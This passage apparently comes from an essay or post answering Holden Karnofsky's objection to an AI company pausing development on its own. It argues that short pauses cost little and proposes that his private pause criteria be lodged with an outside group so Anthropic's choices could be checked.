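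Karnofsky's main objection is that a company will probably become convinced of the danger well before it can convince anyone else, so a pause at that moment might be wasted. This is a good argument against promising to stop for years, but a much weaker one against promising to stop for a few months, because a short pause would cost a rich company little even if it came at the wrong time.

He also writes that he has a private document describing when he thinks a company should pause alone, and that he may publish a version of it. He could give a dated copy to an outside group now, so that someone outside the company would at least know if those circumstances arose and Anthropic carried on.
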